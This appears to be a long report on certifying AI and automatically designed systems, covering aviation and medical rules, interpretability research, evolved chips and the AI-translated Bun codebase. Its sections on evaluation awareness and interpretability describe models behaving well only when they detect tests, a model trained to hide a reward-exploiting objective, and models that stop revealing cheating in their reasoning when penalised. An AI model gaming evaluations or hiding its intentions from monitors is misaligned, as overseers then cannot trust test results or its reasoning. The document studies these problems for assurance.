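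System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, still treated evaluation awareness as a problem in 2026. Their figures are hard to compare because developers use different tests and count different things. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting written mentions can underestimate awareness. A model may also mention tests out of general suspicion. If its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 20 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real tasks, those mentions would not distinguish tests from real tasks.

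A clean test record is weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Suppose the model recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 tests are informative, and they give the same confidence that it fails less than once in 200 tasks. If it recognises every test, the record supports no claim about real use. An assessor can make this correction only if she knows the recognition rate and if the unrecognised tests still resemble real tasks.

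### Hiding the test or inspecting the mechanism

Covert testers try to remove the features that give a test away. A vehicle inspector can borrow a car from its owner and drive it on ordinary roads. Someone testing an AI model can mix test tasks at random among real ones, then check how well they are hidden by running a separate program to pick them out. If that program does no better than chance, the tests are fairly well hidden, though a more capable model might still detect a difference that the program missed. When the design can't detect the test, the results are ordinary behavioural evidence again.

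Thompson's circuit behaved differently when the room was warmer or colder. It did not detect the test, so hiding the test would not have helped. Testers can look for this kind of dependence by changing one condition at a time. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method of this sort, which uses only vehicle tests to find suspicious changes in a car's emission controls.

Some hazards are hard to test for covertly. A tester can't let an AI model steal real money to see whether it will, and a convincing imitation of a bank is expensive to build. Covert tests also lose their value if the developer later uses them in training, because the next model may learn to recognise them.

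Inspecting a design's mechanism can reveal that it recognises tests, even if it has passed every one. In Volkswagen's code, the stored curves were strong evidence by themselves. A neural network has no such written rule, and methods for interpreting its internal computations are only partly reliable. If researchers find what looks like a signal for "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse, much as Thompson fixed cells in his circuit to see which ones mattered. This experiment needs inspection to identify the signal and behavioural evidence to show whether it has any effect.

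D'Argenio and Köhl survey formal methods against emissions fraud, some of which analyse the software directly while others test it from outside. The Volkswagen case is a poor guide to which approach is better, because they served different purposes. Road tests of three cars revealed the discrepancy without access to the code. Reading the code then explained the discrepancy and made it possible to check hundreds of software versions, at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on rollers. Nobody knows how many defeat devices both approaches have missed.

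A blind trial would be a fairer comparison. A referee could prepare forty systems, half of which behave worse whenever they detect that they are not under test. Two teams with equal budgets would predict how often each system will misbehave during a later period of ordinary use, one using only covert tests and the other only inspecting the systems' internals. The better method would be the one that predicted more accurately across all forty systems, including the twenty without this flaw, because a method that flags every system is useless. The referee should then repeat the trial with models that acquired the flaw in ordinary training, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find than an unintended one.

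## What machine-learning guidance asks of explanations, and whether methods supply it

Regulators have not waited for such a trial. In draft aviation guidance, they already ask applicants to explain how a trained network produces its results, and rules for medical devices and for AI in general include related requirements. Researchers have tested several methods of explanation, and many of the results are discouraging.

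### Why requirements cannot be traced to weights

Suppose an applicant wants to certify a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Engineers can write a top-level requirement that the system detect any aeroplane within three kilometres in daylight. With conventional software, they could trace that requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network has nothing comparable to trace it to. It may have ten million weights, most of which affect every output, and no engineer chose any weight's value to meet a requirement.

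Coverage tests lose their value too. The program that runs the network is short, because it repeats the same simple arithmetic for every neuron. Processing one photograph will usually execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the few decisions in the code. The applicant could therefore achieve full MC/DC within minutes and still not know whether the network recognises a glider. A reviewer also cannot find unrequired behaviour by looking for code that never ran, because a network that has learned to find aircraft by their contrails has no separate branch of code for contrails.

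The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise says new methods are needed because requirements may not fully describe what a learned system does, and because its behaviour depends on the data and the learning process. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

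### Learning assurance

EASA developed its substitute, *learning assurance*, with Daedalean, a company that makes vision systems for aircraft. Their joint report, which EASA calls a first major step, added a second cycle to the usual sequence of requirements, design and verification. The applicant verifies the trained model, then verifies it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware.

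EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024) sets out the method in detail. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The learned component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with foreseeable disturbances, and work on new data. Much of the scrutiny that aviation used to apply to code therefore moves to the data.

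The applicant first describes the conditions of use, as an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned component. The traffic detector's operational design domain might specify daylight, visibility above five kilometres, wingspans from 8 to 80 metres and a range of image brightness. The data must then represent those conditions. If one flight in twenty has a low sun ahead, a test set with no such pictures provides little evidence of how the detector will perform on those flights.

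mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the next version of the concept paper, reports that EASA calls these domains a "proxy" for traceability. The engineer cannot link an answer to a requirement, but she can show that the input was within the declared conditions. This is a much weaker link. A domain lists only the variables that somebody thought of, and two pictures that match on all of them may differ in some other way that matters to the network, such as a striped tail.

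### What a generalisation bound can promise

Issue 2 also refers to *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. In a simple version, a developer picks one network from N possible ones by training it on n independent examples. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by no more than

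√((ln N + ln 20) ÷ 2n)

A network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, is one of 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln N is about 554,500. With a million training examples, the margin is 53 percentage points, too wide to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 2.8 billion examples. The margin is so wide because the formula has to hold for every network that training might have produced, including ones that only memorised the examples. Theorists have tighter bounds, but these need further assumptions or measurements of the particular network.

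A separate test set gives a tighter bound. The developer has fixed the network before the test, so N is 1, and 10,000 fresh pictures reduce the margin to 1.2 points. But such a bound is still behavioural evidence, and like any other test result it holds only if the pictures are typical of those the network will receive in service.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

Issue 2 defines explainability as the capability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes *development explainability*, which is for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, from *operational explainability*, which is for pilots and air traffic controllers while they use the system. The first group needs to connect inputs with outputs, find conditions in which the model does badly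 and detect bias.

An engineer working on the traffic detector might want evidence that it responds to wings and fuselages rather than to the horizon. A pilot with ten seconds to act needs to know where the other aircraft is and whether glare has made the detection doubtful. Seeing the network's ten million weights would help neither of them. Only the engineer's kind of explanation could replace part of what traceability gives an assessor, because only it concerns how the network may fail in untested conditions.

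The concept paper aims to open the AI black box "as much as practicable", a phrase that Aviation Today (2021) quoted from an earlier draft. It does not require anyone to understand the network fully. The phrase is realistic, and EASA admits that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. But the phrase sets no minimum, so an applicant with a very opaque network could argue that very little was practicable.

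EASA compensates by restricting where such networks may be used:

- At first it will accept no aircraft component developed by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, if the component contains items at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, it will accept only level D.
- An applicant may not lower the assurance level of an item inside a learned component.
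- Where the other objectives leave some risk because nobody can open the black box far enough, the applicant may have to add a further layer of protection.
- The system must record data for monitoring in service and for accident investigations.

EASA says it imposed the first restriction because it has limited operating experience and lacks accepted ways to meet the harder objectives. In effect, the restriction allows a learned component only where its failure would be "major" at worst. The limit for such failures is one in 100,000 flight-hours, a rate that an airline fleet can confirm in service.

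The ban on lowering assurance levels means that a level A system cannot pair a learned main channel at level C with a level A monitor, as it could with conventional software. This cautious rule gives up a benefit that Bloomfield and Rushby's approach depends on. According to mefby, the new version of the paper proposes an exception that would allow a reduction of one level for a system that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

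The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, considers the framework's premise too permissive. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Developers complain instead that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out.

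### From guidance to rules

None of this was binding in September 2026. EASA issued its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the proposal's aim as systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable". Halldale quotes the agency as saying that the proposed rules limit criticality at first and forbid systems to keep learning in service, so that each new version of a model goes through a controlled change.

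Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, but it had not appeared by then either. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that a human oversees remotely or not at all.

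The industry standard is late as well. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, has been developing it since 2019 under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee's August 2025 slides gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and examples due in mid-2027.

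In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends starting with low-risk uses and treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that learn in operation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on research from 2021 to 2024, concludes that assurance and certification need significant advances before these systems can go into safety-critical equipment. It also assesses ways to reduce risk, including run-time assurance, the approach behind monitors.

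One test of these ideas is PilotEye, a traffic detector from Daedalean that was going through certification with both the FAA and EASA in 2025. AIN (2025) reports that the target was level C. AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance equipment. A pilot who gets no warning from it still has that equipment and her own eyes, so the case for approving PilotEye need not depend on understanding how its network works.

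### What medical and general AI rules ask

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in June 2024. Under these advisory principles, makers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. That qualifier allows for devices whose logic nobody can explain. This agrees with London and with Ghassemi and colleagues, who would rely on measured accuracy.

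In one area of American medicine, an explanation can remove the need for FDA approval. Some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if it lets a doctor independently review the basis of its recommendations, because the doctor is expected to check them. Programs that analyse medical images cannot use this exemption.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Providers must meet both requirements before they sell a system, although they assess their own compliance for many systems.

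The articles apply to aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules, and the objectives in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* include responding to the part of the Act that contains both articles. The timetable has slipped here too, because a law that began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

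| Guidance | What needs explaining | To whom | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | How the system produces its results | Engineers, authorities and investigators; crews and controllers | Planned condition, met as far as practicable |
| FDA principles | Use, development, performance, and logic if available | Doctors, patients and others | Advisory |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough to interpret and use the output | The organisation using the system | Condition of sale if high-risk |
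| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to notice problems and intervene | People overseeing the system | Condition of sale if high-risk |

Only EASA's development explainability requires something like an engineer's knowledge of a hydraulic pump. The others mainly help people use a system whose internal workings stay unknown.

### Pictures that survive a scrambled network

A common way to explain an image classifier is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most influenced its output. If the map for a picture of an aeroplane highlights the wings, an engineer may conclude that the network relies on wings to recognise aeroplanes.

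In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues gave reason to hesitate before relying on these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation, then a popular method, produced much the same map after the researchers had randomized the upper layers. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without having learned anything.

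These are minimum tests, and passing them does not make a method useful for finding faults. In 2022 Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks to rely on misleading signals in their training data, then tested whether various explanation methods revealed this. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know which signal to look for, and an assessor usually does not know. An assessor who suspected that the traffic detector relied on contrails could simply test it on aircraft without them.

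### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, draws a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong some of the time. If it agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases, nobody can trust it on a particular case without knowing whether that case is among the other 10 per cent.

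Rudin would therefore build models that people can read directly. Her best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used. She argues that where many models predict almost equally well, one of them is likely to be simple, so developers should look for it before claiming that an accurate model must be opaque.

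This argument is convincing for tables of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, but weaker for camera images, because no single pixel means anything. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify an answer by showing a similar patch from a training picture. But the network computes the similarity, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that compression or noise people barely notice could change the result, so the patches it matched did not always look alike to a person.

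Some aviation applicants are moving in the direction Rudin argues for. EASA reports that safety requirements are pushing them back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules.

### Clearer models and missed mistakes

An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw how much it added for each feature. The formula used either two features or eight, and its predictions were the same whether or not people could see inside it.

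As expected, participants who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. People who could see a formula's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. In one test, the formula greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave bathrooms a large weight, a problem the visible arithmetic should have exposed. The researchers tentatively attribute the result to information overload, since people studying the numbers may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

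The participants were members of the public with little at stake. Trained pilots might do better, but it isn't safe to assume they would, because Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots' reaction times. An applicant who claims credit for operational explainability should put crews in a simulator, make the system err at realistic moments, and count how many of the errors the crews catch with and without the explanation.

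### Tracing computations inside language models

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* use a network's weights and internal activity to try to recover the algorithm it has learned. They aim for an account of the network's intermediate steps that they can test by intervening on those steps, which saliency maps don't provide.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence of a mechanism because the intervention changed the answer as the explanation predicted.

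They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model output a description of the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An assessor who accepted that explanation would have been wrong about the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

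A second Anthropic project came closer to an assessor's task. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the team that could only ask it questions did not. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result does not show how much inspecting the weights helped. The study also covered only one model, with a fault planted by the researchers.

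Other results from 2025 count against the field's main tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features". Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. A Google DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests with these features. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, although it doesn't explain how the model works. The team then gave the features lower priority in its research.

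Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Adebayo's check to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. An automated procedure that scores how well people could interpret the features gave similar results for these models and for properly trained ones. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

Researchers have since taken different approaches. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero and found compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. This is close to Rudin's advice, although such models need far more computation to reach a given ability. DeepMind's team announced that December that it would pursue narrower problems on which it could measure progress, instead of complete reverse engineering.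 Developers also use the methods to investigate particular incidents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes one such investigation, of a model that worked out one answer to a problem and kept writing another. A partial explanation of a single event is often enough for an investigator, but an assessor needs to know about events that have not happened yet.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

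Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People or other programs can read it, and it often reveals a plan to cheat on a task. It is the easiest explanation to obtain, but it may leave out what drove the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

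A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, found that a large model that reasons briefly can perform as well as a smaller one that reasons at length, but its shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to detect.

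Not all the evidence points to decline. Guan and colleagues found that the ordinary reinforcement learning they studied did not much reduce what a monitor could detect. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow rules about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. These results describe particular models and training methods, and a new version may behave differently, so an assessor who gave credit for readable reasoning would have to measure it again for every version. The assessor would also want the developer to show that training had not rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked.

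### Understanding that shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they studied small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. They aimed to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy.

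There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a computer can run the network on all of them. This *brute-force* proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but for lists of twenty numbers it would need more than 10³⁶ runs.

Inspection shows that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number in the list and then copies that number to the output. A proof can use this mechanism by establishing that the largest number's effect outweighs the worst interference the others could cause. It can do so by examining numbers three at a time, which gives only 64³, or 262,144, combinations. If the account of the mechanism were false, the proof would fail or guarantee very little, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

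Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism and generally guaranteed lower accuracy than brute-force proofs did. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed higher accuracy.

Effects that the explanation leaves out make such proofs hard to extend to larger networks. Suppose 100 of these effects can each shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and their total will typically be no more than about 0.1. But a proof must allow for the worst case, a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues call these effects *structureless errors* and found that they compound as proofs get shorter. A frontier language model has far more of them, and its task has no specification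 as exact as "output the largest number".

Network verifiers such as those in the ACAS Xu work also produce proofs, but they search through cases without using an account of what the network has learned. Compact proofs suggest that such an account could replace some of the computing this search requires.

### What would earn certification credit

EASA (2026) states an aviation principle for AI-based tools used by approved organisations that also suits interpretability methods. If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without independently checking it, someone must first qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. An interpretability method used to conclude that a network has no hidden faults is such a tool, because nobody has another way to check the result. A compact proof would need less qualification, since a simple program can check it.

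Qualification could use the blind trial between inspectors and covert testers, with networks that do the applicant's kind of task. Suppose the trial uses 200 traffic detectors, 100 of which have learned a dangerous shortcut such as relying on contrails. The method flags 97 of these and wrongly flags 5 of the other 100, which are sound. With only 100 faulty networks in the trial, the method's true miss rate could be as high as 7.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

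Now let an assessor be 90 per cent sure that a new detector has no such shortcut. If the method clears it, her doubt falls from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.076) ÷ (0.1 × 0.076 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.9 per cent

She can combine this with evidence of failure-free running, using the cautious reasoning of Strigini and Povyakalo. To claim that shortcuts cause a failure less than once in 100,000 hours, she would need about 4,000 failure-free hours without the inspection and about 330 with it. An applicant would pay to save more than nine-tenths of a flight-test programme, and an authority could defend the saving. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same inspection would reduce the failure-free hours needed from 40 million to about 3.3 million, which is still too many to fly before approval.

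The calculation covers only the kind of fault tested in the trial. The detector's ordinary misses, in haze or glare, need separate tests. The trial must also include faults that arose in ordinary training, and the method must give different results on a trained network and a scrambled one. No one has yet published such a trial on a safety-critical component with enough networks to estimate how often inspection misses a fault.

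## Which approaches still work when no expert can follow the design

Engineers already use some designs they cannot explain and others too large for anyone to have read in full, including antennas, radio chips and a widely used program. None of these needed a safety certificate, but their makers still had to decide what to check in place of a full explanation.

### Evolved antennas and radio chips

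In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, Space Technology 5, carrying antennas that a computer had evolved. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* lists the original requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, cover a wide range of directions, and reflect no more than about 0.8 per cent of the transmitted power. Two evolutionary algorithms generated wire shapes and scored them in a simulator. The best antenna from each performed about as well as one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

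NASA built and measured the antennas as well as simulating them, because the simulations usually replaced the satellite with a simple flat surface. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate. The mission's requirements changed during these tests, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The engineers mostly just rewrote the scoring rule and ran the algorithms again. Tech Briefs reports that within a month they had built and tested prototypes of two new designs, one of which flew.

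In 2024, a Princeton team published a method for designing parts of radio chips. The team trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal would behave, then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good patterns. It had a handful of the chips made, and they worked. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the team's leader, Kaushik Sengupta, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The system also produces faulty elements that human designers have to correct, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. Electronics For You describes later Princeton work in which chips made from AI-generated layouts matched and sometimes outperformed those designed by experienced engineers.

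*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program from a group at the University of Southern California that designs chips without machine learning. The program divides up to seven layers of metal into small pixels, then adds or removes metal at random. It simulates the circuit after every change and keeps only the changes that improve performance. One component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. The program allows only layouts that a factory can make, and a commercial factory has made the chips. Vinay Chenna, who wrote the program, and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, say they cannot yet explain why the layouts work so well.

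In all these cases people wrote the scoring rule and a computer found the design, as with the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The makers then relied on simulation and measurements of the finished part. This is reasonable for an antenna, because engineers can measure its few requirements directly and its behaviour usually varies smoothly with frequency. Engineers still have to test the part in different surroundings, since Thompson's evolved circuit worked at one temperature and misbehaved at others. But a poor radio chip usually only loses a signal, and none of these projects had to show a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours.

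### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude model that did the translation. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The agents took eleven days to produce a Rust version that passed all the tests, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

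A careful reviewer might read 150 lines of code an hour. At that rate, reading the original once would take about 3,600 hours, or more than two working years. The Rust version has grown to about 780,000 lines, which would take 5,200 hours. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, so 520 people would have had to read continuously to keep up.

Sumner relied on other checks:

- Bun's existing tests had to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. On one of them, they made almost 1.4 million separate checks.
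- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They worked without the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to look for reasons why the code was wrong.
- Sumner compared much of the new code with the old himself, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

He merged the new version into the main code before he was confident enough to release it. His team then ran eleven rounds of AI security review and fed Bun's parsers 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy.

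The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, the Zig code had put a necessary step inside a check that runs in every version of the program. The Rust code put it inside a check that looks almost the same but that the compiler removes from the version users receive, so the step ran only for developers. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but apparently none of the tests did.

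Rust's compiler provided the kind of check that supporters of proofs and monitors want. It rejects many common memory errors, except in blocks that programmers mark as "unsafe". These blocks contain about 27,000 lines, which one person could read in 180 hours. That person would also have to read some of the surrounding code, but far less than the whole program. This makes memory errors manageable, although the missing step and the reduced limit were faults of a different kind.

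Bun's developers also had advantages that makers of a new design would lack. They had a working original to compare with the translation, and existing tests that defined the correct results. Sumner kept the structure the same so that anyone who knew the old code could follow the new. This resembles the slow change that Downer credits for the reliability of airliners. Bun is hard to follow because of its size, but an engineer can therefore still understand any page of it. The port is good evidence that tests and AI review can produce a usable program quickly. It provides little evidence about flight controls, because a crash in Bun usually just means a restart, and the team could fix each fault after a user ran into it.

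### The question nobody asked

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a different danger in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works as promised, and its owner publishes the plans. The generator can also easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have given this answer if asked, but nobody thinks to ask.

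More testing would not show what somebody could build from the generator's parts. A million hours of running without faults are evidence only that it produces power safely. A proof would not help either, because it covers only the properties in the specification. An automated search may make a danger missing from the specification more likely, because it can worsen any property that the scoring rule leaves out. The USC program, for example, would keep a change that made a chip more sensitive to heat if the simulation covered only one temperature.

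CFCs are a better example than the bomb, because nuclear authorities have worried about weapons for as long as civil reactors have existed. Chemists introduced these refrigerants around 1930 to replace toxic and flammable gases, and they passed the tests that people thought to apply. In 1974, more than forty years later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what happened to CFCs high in the atmosphere and worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are simple molecules that chemists understood well, so being able to follow a design does not guarantee that somebody will ask the right question. But once Molina and Rowland had asked it, they could use known chemistry to answer it eleven years before scientists reported the ozone hole.

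One reply to Wentworth is that people can ask the model what else they should be asking. This takes little effort and could have revealed the bomb. For a complicated design, though, the answer might contain thousands of dangers, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. The model may also fail to identify a danger that is as new as ozone loss once was.

Another approach is to set limits broad enough to cover dangers nobody has identified. A cap on the fuel in each generator would restrict both accidents and misuse, and a small first release would limit the harm from an unexpected problem. Neither works as well if the plans are published, because people can ignore the cap and nobody can recall the plans.

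An authority can also estimate how many hazards its experts have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and a second lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6). The teams have listed 46 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If their members had the same training and overlook the same things, the true number is higher. A danger that nobody in the field can imagine will not affect the estimate.

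### How the costs grow

The four positions place different demands on people as designs get more complex, limits get stricter and hazards multiply.

| Position | What people must grasp | More complex design | Stricter failure limit | More hazards | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require understanding | Every part and how the parts interact | Cost rises quickly unless the parts are well separated | Little extra reading, but less room for mistakes | Trace each one through the design | Experts share a wrong assumption |
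| Accept behaviour | The conditions of use, and what counts as failure | Cost rises if there are more conditions to test | Ten times stricter needs ten times the testing | Test each one, or wait for it in service | Rare events or changed conditions |
| Require both | Enough of the mechanism to support the tests | Cost rises mainly on the mechanistic side | Less testing if the explanation is sound | Most of both costs | One mistake undermines both kinds of evidence |
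| Check a proof or monitor | The specification, its assumptions and the checker | Little extra reading, but proofs may need far more computing | A better monitor, or more testing of the main system | Write a property or build a guard for each | A missing property, or no safe fallback |

Interactions between parts make a design so much work to understand. The original Bun had 1,448 Zig files, which form about a million pairs. If engineers divided them into 40 groups that affected each other only through simple connections, they would have to consider about 26,000 pairs, including pairs of files within each group and pairs of groups. An architect can plan such groups in advance. Nothing in an automated search keeps parts separate unless the scoring rule rewards it, and on the USC chips any pixel may affect any other.

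Testing avoids this problem, because an engineer can measure a tangled chip as easily as a tidy one. It struggles with rare failures, where the zero-failure bound applies to simple and complicated designs alike. Long service has one advantage over the other methods, because it can reveal hazards that nobody listed if they occur often enough and somebody notices the harm. Bun's users found the limit on file names this way. But long service is a poor way to learn about harm that is irreversible or affects everyone at once.

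Requiring both mechanistic and behavioral evidence becomes harder as designs become more opaque, because less mechanistic evidence is available. Even if no one can explain how a radio chip works, an assessor can still use the laws of electromagnetism and the simulation to decide which frequencies and temperatures to test. She may have no comparable theory for a large neural network, so she would rely almost entirely on tests.

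The effort needed to build a monitor depends mainly on the hazard, so a drone's boundary monitor stays the same if the program flying the drone becomes a thousand times larger. But each new hazard may need another monitor, and monitors raise false alarms. Fifty monitors that each raise one every 10,000 hours will together interrupt the machine about once every 200 hours. Somebody also has to decide what happens when one monitor signals the machine to stop and another signals it to keep moving.

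### AI reviewers

If people cannot understand a design, other AI systems might review it for them. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. An AI reviewer can explain the design or look for flaws in it. In a debate, two systems argue opposite sides and a person or a weaker system decides which is right.

Attacking a design has an advantage over explaining it because people can often check a particular fault much more easily than they could find it. One of Bun's reviewers pointed out that the new code would free a block of memory that another library was still using and would later free again. The code had compiled and looked plausible, but an engineer could confirm this fault from a few lines. If the reviewer reports nothing, however, the engineer has nothing to check, so she has to know how often it misses faults.

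Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker systems oversee stronger ones in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They used four games, including a debate and a search for a deliberately hidden flaw in code, and rated the players on a scale like the one for chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from eleven games. At that gap, oversight succeeded in about 52 per cent of cases in the debate game but only 10 per cent in the code game. The games are artificial and the figures rest on a fitted model, but the code game, where oversight did worse, is closer to an assessor's task.

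In a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems had argued opposite sides than after consulting one. Participants could use ordinary knowledge of the world to assess the arguments, but an assessor may have no such knowledge about why a chip layout works.

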